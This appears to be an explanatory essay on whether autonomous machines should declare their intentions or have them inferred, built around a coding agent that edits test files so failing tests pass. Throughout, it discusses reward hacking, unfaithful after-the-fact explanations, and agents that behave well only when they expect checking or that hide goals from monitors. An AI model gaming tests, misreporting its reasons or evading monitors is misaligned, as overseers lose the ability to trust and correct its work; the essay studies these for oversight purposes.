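# Should Autonomous Machines State Their Intentions, or Should Observers Infer Them?

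## What it means to state an intention and to have one inferred

An autonomous machine is a robot or software agent that chooses its own steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Its overseers need to know what it is trying to do to predict its next steps and judge its past ones. The machine can state its intention in a plan, a written trace of its reasoning or an answer to a question, or an observer can infer the intention from other evidence, chiefly the machine's actions.

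Suppose a programmer has a faulty program and a file of tests, which are short pieces of code that run the program on known inputs and compare its output with the output the programmer expects. Several tests fail, and the programmer tells a software agent to make them pass. The agent edits the test file, changing the expected outputs to whatever the program currently produces. All the tests now pass, but the program is still faulty.

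Coding agents do behave like this. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, quote a developer's complaint that an assistant "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing the bug. *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming problems for studying such shortcuts, includes editing the test files as one of them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this "test-oracle tampering", where the oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct.

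An observer who has only the edit knows which lines changed and that the tests pass, but it is harder to tell why the agent made the edit, because tests can be wrong. Zhong and colleagues deliberately put wrong tests into their benchmark, including one that requires a prime-checking function to classify 7 as not prime. An engineer who came across that test in ordinary work would have good reason to correct it. The edit is therefore equally consistent with an agent that thought the expected outputs were mistakes and one that took the quickest way to pass. If more of the record showed that the agent never looked at the program or its specification, the innocent explanation would be harder to believe.

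An observer may also have the agent's reasoning trace, the text a language model writes for itself while working toward an answer or action. The trace might contain a remark that the fault is hard to find and that changing the expected outputs would be faster, or a remark that the specification requires rounding up while the tests are written for rounding down. Either remark gives the observer a possible reason for the agent's action, and the programmer can check the one about rounding against the specification.

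The programmer can also ask the agent afterwards why it changed the tests. Suppose it replies that the expected outputs were out of date. That may be the reason it acted on, or it may equally be one it came up with after seeing the finished edit and the question. The reply still has some use, because the programmer can check whether the outputs were out of date, but it is weaker evidence of what led to the edit.

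### Intention as plan and as knowledge

An agent's intention is the goal or plan that guides what it does, as distinct from the effects it merely causes. If the faulty program later miscalculates someone's wages, the agent's edit helped cause the error, though the agent may not have intended it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses a man who is paid to pump water into a house and carries on after he realises that the water is poisonous. He foresees the harm and is hardly innocent of it, but harming the household is not his goal.

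The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treats intentions as parts of plans. He argues that someone can want something more than anything else without intending to pursue it. On his account, an agent that intends to do something has settled on doing it, tends not to reconsider, and starts from that decision in working out how to do it. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman adds that people sometimes settle on one of several options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. So an observer who knew all of someone's desires and beliefs could still fail to predict the choice. If two repairs to the program are equally good, only the agent's plan determines which one it will make, which is a reason to have the agent state its plan.

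Plans in Bratman's sense are also partial, and the agent fills them in as it goes. An agent may decide to make the tests pass before it decides how. If it announces that goal at the outset, the announcement is true but omits the method, which the programmer would most like to know.

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) defines a machine's intention narrowly, as the state of the world that the agent plans towards. This definition leaves open what sort of mind, if any, the machine has. In some older designs, programmers wrote the intentions into the code, where anyone could read them, but agents that acquire their behaviour through machine learning don't contain intentions written out explicitly in this way.

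Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. The question does not apply if the agent did not know it was doing the thing, or knew only because it noticed. Someone who is pumping water can say so without looking at their own arms, while a bystander has to look. Anscombe called what the agent has knowledge without observation.

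An act can be described in many ways, and the agent may not know that all of them apply. Oedipus intentionally struck a man without knowing that the man was his father, so he did not intentionally strike his father. Similarly, the coding agent may know that it is changing an expected output without knowing that it is concealing a fault. In that case, if the programmer asks why it concealed the fault, it can truthfully answer that it did not know it was doing so.

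If Anscombe is right about people, an agent has a way of knowing its own intention that no observer has, which would be the main reason to ask it. Philosophers dispute how much an agent can know in this way. Donald Davidson imagined a man trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes, who knows that he is trying but not whether he is succeeding. Paul Grice thought that people infer what they are doing from the state of their own will and what they know of their abilities. Even on Grice's view, the agent starts from something an observer lacks. Whether a language model's description of its own act has any comparable source is an empirical question that the philosophy of human action cannot answer.

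Anscombe thought an agent's stated intention could be challenged. She held that an agent cannot claim to do one thing in order to achieve another while accepting that the first will not produce the second. Suppose the agent claims that it changed the expected outputs so that the program would calculate correctly. If the programmer points out that the change leaves the program exactly as it was, and the agent agrees, it has to give up the claim. Anscombe also observed, as *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* notes, that when people describe what someone is doing, they usually end up listing intentional actions. An observer can therefore often infer an intention just by giving an ordinary description of what is going on.

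### The shopping list

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but they differ in what counts as a mistake. Suppose tea is on both lists but coffee is in the basket. The detective has made an error in his record, while the shopper has bought the wrong thing, which changing his list would not fix. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), the detective alters the list and the shopper alters the contents of the basket. Anscombe describes the shopper's kind of mistake as one of performance, not judgment, provided he was not simply misinformed about what he could do or how to do it.

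A stated intention is like a shopper's list, which the shopper is supposed to follow, while an observer's account of what the machine is doing is like a detective's record of the purchases, which is supposed to match them. Suppose an agent tells a programmer that it will repair the rounding function and leave the tests alone, and then edits the tests. A log that omitted the edit would be inaccurate, and someone should correct it. The stated intention, according to Anscombe, can turn out false either because the speaker was lying or because the speaker did not carry it out. The programmer cannot tell from the mismatch alone which happened, since the agent may never have had the plan, or may have dropped it when the repair proved difficult. But the programmer does learn that the agent departed from its stated plan, and could not have learned this if the agent had not stated one.

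The running example has the same structure. The expected outputs in a test file are a standard for the program, as the shopping list is for the basket, so when the two disagree the programmer normally wants the program changed. The agent instead treated the expected outputs like a detective's record and changed them to match what the program produced. That was right if the tests were out of date.

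### Language models, training and monitors

The agent in the example runs on a language model, a program that computes which word or part of a word is likely to come next in a text. The model adds one such piece, then repeats the computation on the longer text. It produces answers, lines of code and commands to edit a file this way, and ordinary software then carries out the commands.

A model first learns to do this from a very large body of human writing. Developers then commonly apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For programming tasks, the reward may depend only on whether the tests pass. This allows reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. For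 example, a model could edit the tests so that they pass.

The definition of reward hacking can depend on intention. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses a language model as a judge, which counts an edit as a hack if its purpose is to pass the tests by some means other than a correct general solution. The judge must therefore attribute a purpose to the edit. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by instructing agents to follow the specification and then making the tests contradict it, so that any pass is a violation, whatever the agent intended. This works only in a benchmark, because tests elsewhere are not deliberately made to contradict the specification.

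Many recent systems are reasoning models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers train these models to reason at length in text before they act or give a final answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers usually reward the final result and do not score the trace itself, so training shapes the trace only through its contribution to a good result. Korbak and colleagues find this hopeful, because the trace may then contain things that the reward discourages in the answer, including an intent to misbehave. They do not extend this hope to the reasoning a user gets by asking an ordinary model to think aloud, which is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the model's other output. They also accept that traces are incomplete.

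A monitor is a person or program that reads a machine's actions, its reasoning trace or both, and flags misconduct. Someone can then block the action, substitute a safer one or examine the case more closely. An action-only monitor reads what the machine does and outputs, but not its trace. In the running example, such a monitor could flag every change to a test file, which would catch the agent but also any engineer who corrects a bad test.

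### Four kinds of report

People use the word "report" for at least four things a machine might produce, and an overseer can learn something different from each.

The main advantage of a declared plan is that it comes before the action, so a programmer who reads "I will update the expected outputs" can object while the tests are still intact. The programmer can also compare the agent's later actions with the plan. Bratman and Anscombe identify its weaknesses: the plan may be too incomplete to mention the important step, and the agent may not keep to it.

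The reasoning trace appears while the agent is working. A declaration is addressed to somebody, whereas the model itself reads the trace as it writes the next part. The trace could therefore show an overseer a consideration while it is affecting the choice, including one that the agent would leave out of a declaration. Experiments are needed to establish how far traces do this. What the overseer can learn also depends on their level of access. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels: the model's internal computation, the raw trace, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation that a user sees. Each step away from the computation can lose information or add distortion. A summary, for example, might drop the hesitation and backtracking in the raw trace and make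 the reasoning look tidier than it was.

An after-the-fact explanation is an account of an action given after the agent has chosen it. It can help someone who was not watching understand a long record, and it can show how an action fits a goal. But it calls for caution because whoever produces it already knows the action it has to fit. It may also come from something other than the machine. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) build explanations of an agent's behaviour from observations of its actions and surroundings, with no access to its program. Such an explanation can read like the agent's own account, but the intention it describes has been inferred. The researchers warn that people who attribute intentions to an opaque machine by analogy with human behaviour risk deceiving themselves.

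An overseer who asks an agent a direct question chooses the subject. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues separate three easily confused questions: what the agent wants to do now, how it plans to do it, and why it would take a particular action in a particular situation. The coding agent could answer that it wants the tests to pass, that it will change the expected outputs, and that it will do this because it could not find the fault. A programmer who asked only what it wanted would hear nothing alarming. The overseer can also ask a question narrow enough for the answer to be checked, such as "Did you change any test?", and a monitor can read the agent's reasoning as well as its answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes asking a model follow-up questions and monitoring the reasoning traces it writes in response. But a pointed question also reveals what the overseer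 suspects.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

A report's faithfulness is easy to confuse with its monitorability. Faithfulness is the degree to which the report names the factors that produced the behaviour. Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing, including whether it is misbehaving.

Li and colleagues call a step in a reasoning trace faithful only if the model's internal activity represents the content of the step and this representation helps to cause the output. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) holds that nobody can observe the relevant computation directly, so it measures faithfulness by whether reading the trace helps a predictor to foresee the model's answer to a similar question. Monitorability, by contrast, always depends on who is monitoring. Li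 and colleagues count a behaviour as monitorable for a given class of monitors if a monitor in that class detects it more accurately than a simple baseline on new cases.

A report can be monitorable without being fully faithful. OpenAI's alignment blog gives the example of a model that uses 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication without writing it down. The trace omits a step, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow the working.

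The reverse case needs a more technical test file. Suppose the tests allow a small margin of error, and the agent widens it because of a long numerical argument, which the trace sets out in full, exactly as the agent used it. The argument contains a mistake, and the wider margin lets the fault through, but the monitor does not know enough mathematics to notice. A more expert monitor would help here, but a more candid trace would not, because the trace was already faithful. Korbak and colleagues raise a more extreme possibility, that a model might come to use words with meanings of its own, which would make even an accurate trace unreadable.

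Researchers disagree about which property is worth trying to establish. *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that most practical purposes do not require establishing faithfulness, since every partial view of an agent, including a subset of its actions, leaves out some of the computation. That seems right for a programmer who only wants to catch bad edits. It is less convincing for one who wants to know why the agent made a bad edit in order to prevent another, because a monitor can flag the right edits from a trace that misstates the reason. Li and colleagues ask for separate evidence for each property. In their example, a university might be justified in using a monitor to flag answers swayed by a misleading appeal to authority, but not in showing students the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer.

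The question of whether machines should state their intentions therefore involves two choices. The first is whether to build machines that report their intentions, by requiring declared plans, keeping traces and training for informative answers. The second is whether to rely on those reports when approving an action, trusting a system or assigning blame. A programmer could require a plan and a trace from the coding agent but still accept its work only after running separate tests that the agent cannot edit. A programmer could also rely on traces that nobody designed as reports, which exist because writing them helps the model score well. Reasons for building machines that report are not enough to justify believing the reports, and occasional false reports do not show that machines should stop reporting.

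Reliance also comes in degrees. Korbak and colleagues ask when traces are monitorable enough for a safety case to rely on them substantially, and they point out that a monitor's accuracy alone cannot answer this. A monitor that raises many false alarms can still be useful where the agent can easily try again. One that performs well on ordinary cases may fail against a machine that is trying to evade it.

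## How observers infer a machine's intention from what it does

An overseer who doubts a machine's reports can try to infer its intentions from its behavior instead. People often do this with one another. For example, a driver can tell from how the car ahead moves that its driver is looking for a parking space. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) writes that machines "need not be an open book", but that people must learn to read their motives as they read those of other humans.

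Hooker starts by defining action as behaviour that can be explained both by a mechanism (nerves, circuits, algorithms) and by the agent's reasons. A hiccup has only a mechanical explanation, but holding one's breath to stop the hiccups can also be explained by reasons, since the person may have heard that it works and decided to try it. The reasons can be poor, as long as they are coherent enough to explain the behaviour and an observer can reasonably attribute them to the agent. Anyone who treats a machine as an agent therefore needs some access to its reasons. Hooker thinks partial access is enough, because we spend a lifetime guessing why people do things and treat them as agents even though they are often inscrutable. He also thinks we cannot stop guessing, because whether an act is ethical depends on the reasons for it.

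In Hooker's main example, however, the observer learns the motive by asking the machine. A household robot leaves the dishes unwashed, and when its owner asks why, it answers that its joints are starting to rust and that its mechanic advised it to stay away from water. From the dirty dishes alone, the owner could not have distinguished caution about rust from a fault in the robot's arm.

The way people infer each other's intentions may also not work for machines. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) point out in *Improving Robot Transparency* that the human ability to understand others evolved among humans and other animals, and may depend on assumptions that machines do not satisfy. They conclude that designers have a duty to make machines transparent. Another response is to keep inferring intentions but write down the assumptions, so that an observer can check whether they hold for a particular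 machine.

### Inverse planning

Planning takes an agent from a goal to an action that serves it. Inverse planning runs the other way, from an observed action to the goals that would have made it a sensible choice. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed it as an account of how people understand each other in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). At its simplest it is an application of Bayes' rule:

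P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The observer starts with a prior for each candidate goal, which is the probability they gave that goal before seeing the action. They multiply each prior by the likelihood, the chance that an agent with that goal would act this way, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the programmer considers two possible goals for the coding agent that edited the tests: fixing the bug, or making the tests pass by any means. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

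| Goal | Prior | Chance of editing the tests | Product | Probability after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 76% |
| Make the tests pass by any means | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.030 | 24% |

The edit raises the probability of the suspect goal from 5% to 24%. That large an increase would justify a closer look at the agent's work, but the innocent goal is still about three times as probable. This is because the programmer started out fairly confident in the agent, and agents with the innocent goal sometimes edit tests too.

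The result depends on several assumptions, including that the list of goals is complete. If the agent were pursuing a third goal, the calculation would still divide all the probability between the two listed. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues partly address this with a method that builds a graph of what an opaque agent tends to do in each kind of situation and what tends to follow. The observer then proposes goals and measures how well each explains the behaviour. If none explains it, the observer has a reason to look for another goal.

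The likelihoods are also assumptions, because they depend on a model of how an agent with each goal would behave, including how competent it is. The 0.1 is an estimate of how often an agent that wanted to fix the bug would decide that the tests were wrong. If the programmer knew that this test file was full of errors, 0.5 might be more reasonable, and the probability of the suspect goal after the same edit would be about 6%.

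The simple formula also leaves out what the agent knew. *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer* (Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues, 2018) describes a fuller version, in which the observer estimates the agent's beliefs, desires and intention together. At each moment, the observer estimates what the agent could probably see, what it would then believe, what it would intend given those beliefs and its desires, and how likely its next move would be given that intention. The result becomes the starting point for the next moment.

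Fukuchi and colleagues tried a model of this kind in a simulated field containing two apples, two pears and an agent trained to collect one kind of fruit. An observer could see only the middle of the field. In one episode, the agent turned on the spot and then headed for an apple. The estimated probability that its goal was apples rose quickly once it began to move forward. In another, an agent trained to collect pears first moved towards the apples, and the estimate favoured apples until the agent turned away from them. Both estimates were reasonable given the agent's movements, but for part of the second episode those movements suggested the wrong fruit.

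### The intention quotient

Inverse planning compares possible goals, whereas Cano Córdoba and colleagues measure how far a machine's behaviour served a single outcome. Their method is meant for accountability cases, such as when investigators want to know whether a self-driving car's collision with a pedestrian looks intended or accidental.

The method needs a Markov decision process, which is a model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the probability of each result. It also needs the machine's policy, the rule by which it picks an action in every state. For a given state, a program calculates three probabilities:

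1. P_max, the chance of a collision if the car used whichever policy made a collision most likely.
2. P_min, the chance if it used whichever policy made a collision least likely.
3. P_agent, the chance under the policy the car actually has.

The difference between P_max and P_min is the scope of agency, which measures how much the car's choices could matter. The intention quotient locates the car's own policy within that range:

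intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

If the probability of a collision were 0.9 with the worst possible driver, 0.1 with the best and 0.7 with the car, the scope would be 0.8 and the quotient 0.75. The car would be much closer to the worst driver than to the best, and driving would make a great difference to the risk. If the probabilities were 0.84, 0.80 and 0.83, the quotient would again be 0.75, but the scope would be only 0.04. A collision would be likely whatever the car did, so the quotient would be very weak evidence of what the car was aiming at.

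For a whole sequence of events, the method averages the quotients of the individual states, giving more weight to states where the car had more influence. Investigators set thresholds in advance. In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues required an average scope of at least 0.5 before reaching a verdict. A quotient of 0.75 or more then counted as evidence of intention, and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) compares such thresholds to standards of proof, which are stricter in a criminal trial than in a civil one.

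In the case study, a car approaches a crossing on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking its view, and hits a pedestrian. The quotient over the actual events was 0.73, meaning the car behaved much like one trying to hit somebody. But the scope was only 0.18, because the slippery road and blocked view left the car little ability to change the outcome. The result was therefore inconclusive.

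It then turned to counterfactual traces, sequences of events close to the real one but with some circumstances changed. The researchers varied where and how slippery the road was, how cautiously the pedestrian behaved, and whether the truck was there. Each altered sequence still had to be possible in the model and to end in a collision. As the program added sequences in batches of five, the average scope rose, because many of the new situations gave the car more control. With 21 sequences, including the original, the scope had reached 0.50 and the quotient 0.84, enough to find the behaviour intentional.

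The same procedure revealed differences between cars that the original accident did not show. One car's quotient fell to 0.14 after the program had examined 26 sequences, which counted as evidence that the car had not intended the collision. Another car's quotient stayed near 0.53 after 100 sequences, so the method gave no verdict on it. These results depend on what each car would have done on a drier road or with a clearer view, so watching the original accident more closely would not have produced them.

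A low quotient can be misleading, since a machine may pursue a goal imperfectly. Cano Córdoba lists three causes: training may have stopped too early, the machine may be balancing the goal against others, or it may have learned in a world slightly different from the one it now acts in. The method therefore requires only behaviour close to the optimum.

High quotients can also mislead. A car whose only goal is to arrive early would brake late in every version of the street, so its chance of a collision would always be near the maximum, but the collision would be a side effect. To show this, an investigator would have to find a situation in which hitting the pedestrian and arriving early required different driving. Similarly, the coding agent's quotient for "the tests pass" would be close to 1 whether it repaired the program or edited the tests, because either would make passing almost certain.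 The quotient for "the program is still faulty" would distinguish the two, but the agent may not have been aiming to leave the program faulty.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim to find only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because their model leaves out the machine's beliefs. They also need an accurate model of the surroundings and a policy they can analyse within it, which is hard to meet for a machine that runs on a neural network. The street they modelled had about 120,000 states, and a real software project has vastly more. The method is therefore better suited to investigating a well-understood accident than to supervising a coding agent at work.

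### When many goals fit the same behaviour

A more general objection applies to every method of this kind. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set it out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Inverse reinforcement learning runs reinforcement learning backwards: it starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. If the observer assumes that the agent acts optimally, a reward explains the behaviour as long as, in every state,

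value of the action taken ≥ value of any other action

where "value" means the total reward the agent can expect after that action. A reward of zero everywhere always passes this test, because every action is then worth zero. An agent that wants nothing at all is therefore consistent with any behaviour whatever. Many other rewards may pass as well. Ng and Russell dealt with this by adding preferences of their own, for example for rewards that made the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. The behaviour itself did not supply those preferences.

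The problem gets worse if the agent may not be rational. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, describes behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward and a planner that turns the reward into actions. The observer sees only the behaviour, and for any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour. The coding agent could be a competent agent that wants the tests to pass, or a confused one that wants the program to work and thinks that matching the outputs repairs it. It could even want the tests to fail and always choose the worst action for achieving that.

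The last reading is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring simple explanations does not, in general, exclude such readings. Some absurd combinations of goals and competence are about as simple as any explanation can be, since "does the opposite of what it wants" takes hardly more words to specify than "does what it wants". An observer needs assumptions about how the agent's goals and competence are related, and behaviour alone cannot provide them.

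Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. If two goals make everything the programmer sees equally likely, her observations won't change the odds between them, even after a thousand tasks.

For oversight, it is particularly important to distinguish an agent that always tries to fix the bug from one that does so only when it expects somebody to check, and otherwise makes the tests pass by any means. If the second agent can tell when somebody is checking, the two behave identically in every case the programmer sees, so more observation of the same sort won't distinguish them.

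Defenders of inference can answer that most rival goals lead to different behavior in some situation, so the observer should look at more situations. In the running example, each edit to the tests is six times as likely under the suspect goal as under the innocent one. After one edit, the probability of the suspect goal is 24%. A second edit, on a separate task, would raise it to about 65%, and a third to about 92%. These figures assume that the tasks are independent, which they may not be. If one mistaken belief about the specification led an honest agent to edit all three files, the second and third edits would add very little evidence.

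One well-chosen situation can reveal more about a machine's intention than several ordinary ones. Suppose the programmer gives the agent a task whose tests she has already confirmed to be correct, so that an agent trying to fix the bug would edit them only 1% of the time. A single edit now raises the probability of the suspect goal from 5% to about 76%. Counterfactual traces extend this reasoning to situations that never occurred, which an investigator can examine if she has the machine's policy. But the model has to include whatever the machine responds to. If a car drives differently when it detects an inspector, and the model of the street has no variable for inspectors, no counterfactual trace will reveal this.

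Better priors also help. People read each other fairly well partly because they can assume that others want roughly the same things and make familiar mistakes. An observer of a machine can replace some of these assumptions with knowledge of how its developers trained it. If the developers rewarded the coding agent only for passing tests, a prior of 5% for the suspect goal looks too low. With a prior of 20%, the probability of that goal would rise to 60% after a single edit.

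These replies are convincing when the overseer has a few plausible goals for the machine in mind and can create situations that distinguish between them. They are much weaker against a machine that can recognise those situations. The overseer then needs either a test the machine cannot recognise or evidence other than its observed behaviour. This choice arises in practice when monitoring language-model agents.

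### People watching a simple robot

Most people who meet a robot supply the candidate goals and the likelihoods from their own experience, without calculating anything. Two early experiments tested how well this works. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson reported the first, a pilot study, in *What Does the Robot Think?* (2016) and added the second in a 2017 paper.

The robot, a small tracked vehicle called R5, moved around a pen looking for people. Its program ranked six "drives" by priority. It slept to save its battery, stopped and signalled for help if its motors were under strain, and scanned ahead whenever it was moving. If it sensed heat that might come from a human, it moved about and flashed coloured lights to encourage the person to walk in front of it, which helped confirm the detection. Otherwise it backed away from nearby obstacles or roamed.

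In the first experiment, 45 people watched a video of about five minutes in which R5 moved among objects and a researcher interacted with it. The experimenters had split them into two groups matched as closely as possible, especially in gender and the number of programmers. One group of 22 saw only the robot, while the other 23 people also saw a live diagram that highlighted each drive as it became active. Everyone then described in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. A researcher who did not know which group the answers came from gave each participant a total score between 0 and 6. Those who saw only the robot averaged 1.86, and those who also saw the diagram averaged 3.39.

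The second experiment took place over three days at a science centre in Bristol, where 55 adult visitors watched the real robot. A large screen beside the pen showed the diagram during some periods and was off during others. The 28 people without the diagram averaged 1.89, and the 27 with it averaged 3.52. In both experiments, a difference of this size would be unlikely to arise by chance.

The people who watched without the diagram were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the video experiment, 68% of them said they understood what the robot was trying to do, but their average score was less than a third of the maximum. With the diagram, that figure rose only to 74%, although the answers were much better. At the science centre, the diagram improved the answers and also raised the share of people who said they understood, from 50% among those who didn't see it to 89% among those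 who did.

Several people with science or engineering degrees attributed purposes to R5 that it did not have, even after seeing the diagram. One thought it might be making a three-dimensional map of the area and getting ready to throw something into a bucket. Another thought it was aiming for a black spot in a picture. Wortham and colleagues suggest that people without an accurate model of the robot put together a plausible story from the surroundings and what they already know about robots. In terms of inverse planning, these observers did not consider the true goal, and one of them inferred a false goal from a bucket in the pen.

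In the video experiment, 65% of people who saw the diagram thought the robot was "thinking", compared with 36% of those who didn't, though the two groups rated it as equally intelligent. The researchers had expected that seeing the machinery would make people less inclined to describe the robot in human terms. At the science centre, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

These studies are small, about ten years old, and tested a very simple machine. The diagram could show R5's priorities accurately because they were written into its program, which isn't true of a machine that learns its behavior. The studies still count against the idea that people will read machines correctly just by watching them, because people misread R5 even though it was far simpler than the machines Hooker had in mind.

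The more recent *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for designing such displays, covering what a machine communicates, when and through which sense. A machine might show its current state, the reasoning behind its behaviour or what it will do next, as when a cleaning robot projects its planned path onto the floor. This information might concern a single movement, a short sequence or an overall goal. How much the machine should show depends on how well people know the task. Someone familiar with the task can infer the machine's intention from a few cues, while someone new to it needs the machine to explain its reasoning or next steps. In urgent moments, too much information can make people perform worse.

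That advice implies that a machine's reports and observers' inferences can partly substitute for each other. It also fits the R5 results, since visitors to a science centre had little idea what goals a small tracked robot was likely to have. But familiarity can also mislead observers, for example if a programmer expects a software agent to edit tests for the same reasons human engineers do.

### Movement that makes a goal easy to infer

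A machine can also help observers by choosing actions that are easy to interpret. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa call a movement predictable if it is what an observer who knows the goal would expect. They call it legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the movement.

Moving predictably can conflict with revealing the goal early. Suppose two cups stand side by side and a robot arm reaches for the left one. The direct path is the predictable one, but at first it looks much the same as the path to the right cup. If the arm instead swings wide to the left, the movement is less efficient and a little odd, but the observer knows early on which cup it is heading for.

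Bayes' rule explains why a predictable movement can be less legible than an unusual one. Suppose an arm is equally likely to reach for the left or the right cup, and it starts along the direct path 60% of the time when its target is the left cup and 50% of the time when its target is the right. An observer who sees that start would put the probability of the left cup at only 55%. Suppose the arm also swings wide to the left 10% of the time when its target is the left cup and 1% of the time when its target is the right. The wide swing is less common for either target, but seeing it raises the probability of the left cup to 91%. Predictability depends on how probable the movement is given the goal, while legibility depends on how probable the goal is given the movement.

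To move legibly, a robot needs a model of how people will interpret its movements. Fukuchi and colleagues built such a model for a learning agent, which uses it to estimate what intention a human watcher would attribute to it, given what the watcher can see. They built it mainly to help robots understand remarks addressed to them. If a person holding a pear says "you can get this", the robot has to work out that the person thinks it wants a pear. An agent with the same model could also detect that heading towards the apples on its way to the pears was giving the wrong impression, and take a different route.

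Legible motion lies between a report and ordinary behaviour. The observer still infers the goal from what the machine does, and because the movement is part of carrying out the task, it is harder to fake than a sentence. An arm that swings left and then takes the cup on the right has to travel further, and observers soon see that their first guess was wrong. But the machine chooses the movement partly for its effect on the observer, and a machine that can work out how to reveal its goal through movement can also work out how to hide it. Observers who assume the machine would have moved the same way unwatched will give the movement too much weight.

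A coding agent could do something similar. Before changing the test file, it could run the program on the failing case and work out the right answer from the specification. It could then submit the test change as a separate edit for the programmer to accept or reject. An agent trying only to make the tests pass would have little reason to take these steps unless it expected someone to check. The steps take extra time, but they leave a record that helps the programmer tell an honest correction from a shortcut.

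## Machines whose intentions are written into the program

R5's programmers wrote its priorities into its code. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents take this approach further. Their programs keep separate records of what the machine takes to be true, what it is supposed to achieve and which plans it has adopted, and people and other software can look up each record.

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) drew on Bratman's account of intention for this design. Its example is a system that directs aircraft arriving at an airport. The system gets wind readings from only some aircraft at some times, so it has to store what it has learned. Rao and Georgeff call this stored information beliefs, and some of it may be wrong. The system also needs a list of its objectives, or desires, which may conflict. For example, it may be unable to land one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while also making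 the most of the runway.

The system needs to store its intentions separately because conditions change while it is calculating or acting. If it recalculated everything after each change in the wind, its answer could be out of date before it finished, but if it never reconsidered, it would carry on with plans that could no longer succeed. The system therefore records the course of action it has chosen and keeps to it until something important changes. In OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, the component that set the landing order kept to its schedule until it believed either that every aircraft had landed or that the next one had no chance of arriving on time. It did not start again when the wind changed but every aircraft was still on time.

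Programmers write the plans in advance. Each plan has a trigger, which is the event that makes the plan relevant; a precondition, which must hold before the machine can use the plan; and a body, which lists actions and smaller goals. When the machine adopts a plan, the program puts it on a stack, together with the plans for its smaller goals.

Rao and Georgeff accept that a machine could behave this way without storing its beliefs, desires and intentions separately. They still recommend storing them separately, partly because it helps when the machine has to communicate with people or other software. They also report that changing the pilots' tactics in an air-combat simulator had taken two months when the tactics were rules in the programming language FORTRAN, but took less than a day once they were plans.

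### One cycle of a delivery robot

Suppose a robot is taking a parcel to Room 12. It has three plans for getting there:

- East route: drive down the east corridor, unless the robot believes it is blocked.
- West route: drive down the west corridor, if the robot believes that only the east one is blocked.
- Wait: stop for five minutes and look again, if the robot believes the east corridor is blocked.

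The robot is in the east corridor when its sensor software reports an obstacle. The program stores the belief that the corridor is blocked and drops the east route, which is now impossible. It keeps the goal of reaching Room 12 and adds an event to its queue, recording that this goal has no route. The next cycle follows Rao and Georgeff's order.

| Step | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Generate options | Reads the event, compares the plans' preconditions with the stored beliefs, and finds "west route" and "wait" |
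| Deliberate | Chooses "west route", because the programmers ranked moving above waiting |
| Update intentions | Puts "west route" on the stack, above "deliver the parcel to Room 12" |
| Execute | Tells the motors to turn the robot round |
| Collect new events | Receives a signal that the turn is complete |
| Drop finished or impossible items | Keeps both plans, since the parcel is still on board and the west corridor is clear |

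If someone asks the robot why it is heading west, the program can look up the plan on top of the stack, the goal it serves and the belief that met its precondition, and answer, "I have to reach Room 12 and the east corridor is blocked." The program used these same entries to choose the route. If an engineer had changed the belief to "clear" before the cycle began, the robot would have chosen the east route and given a different answer. The coding agent that explained its edit to the tests might have made up a reason to fit the finished edit. The robot's answer avoids that problem as long as the software that writes it copies the stored entries, but an engineer could also write software that replies "for safety reasons" whatever the entries are.

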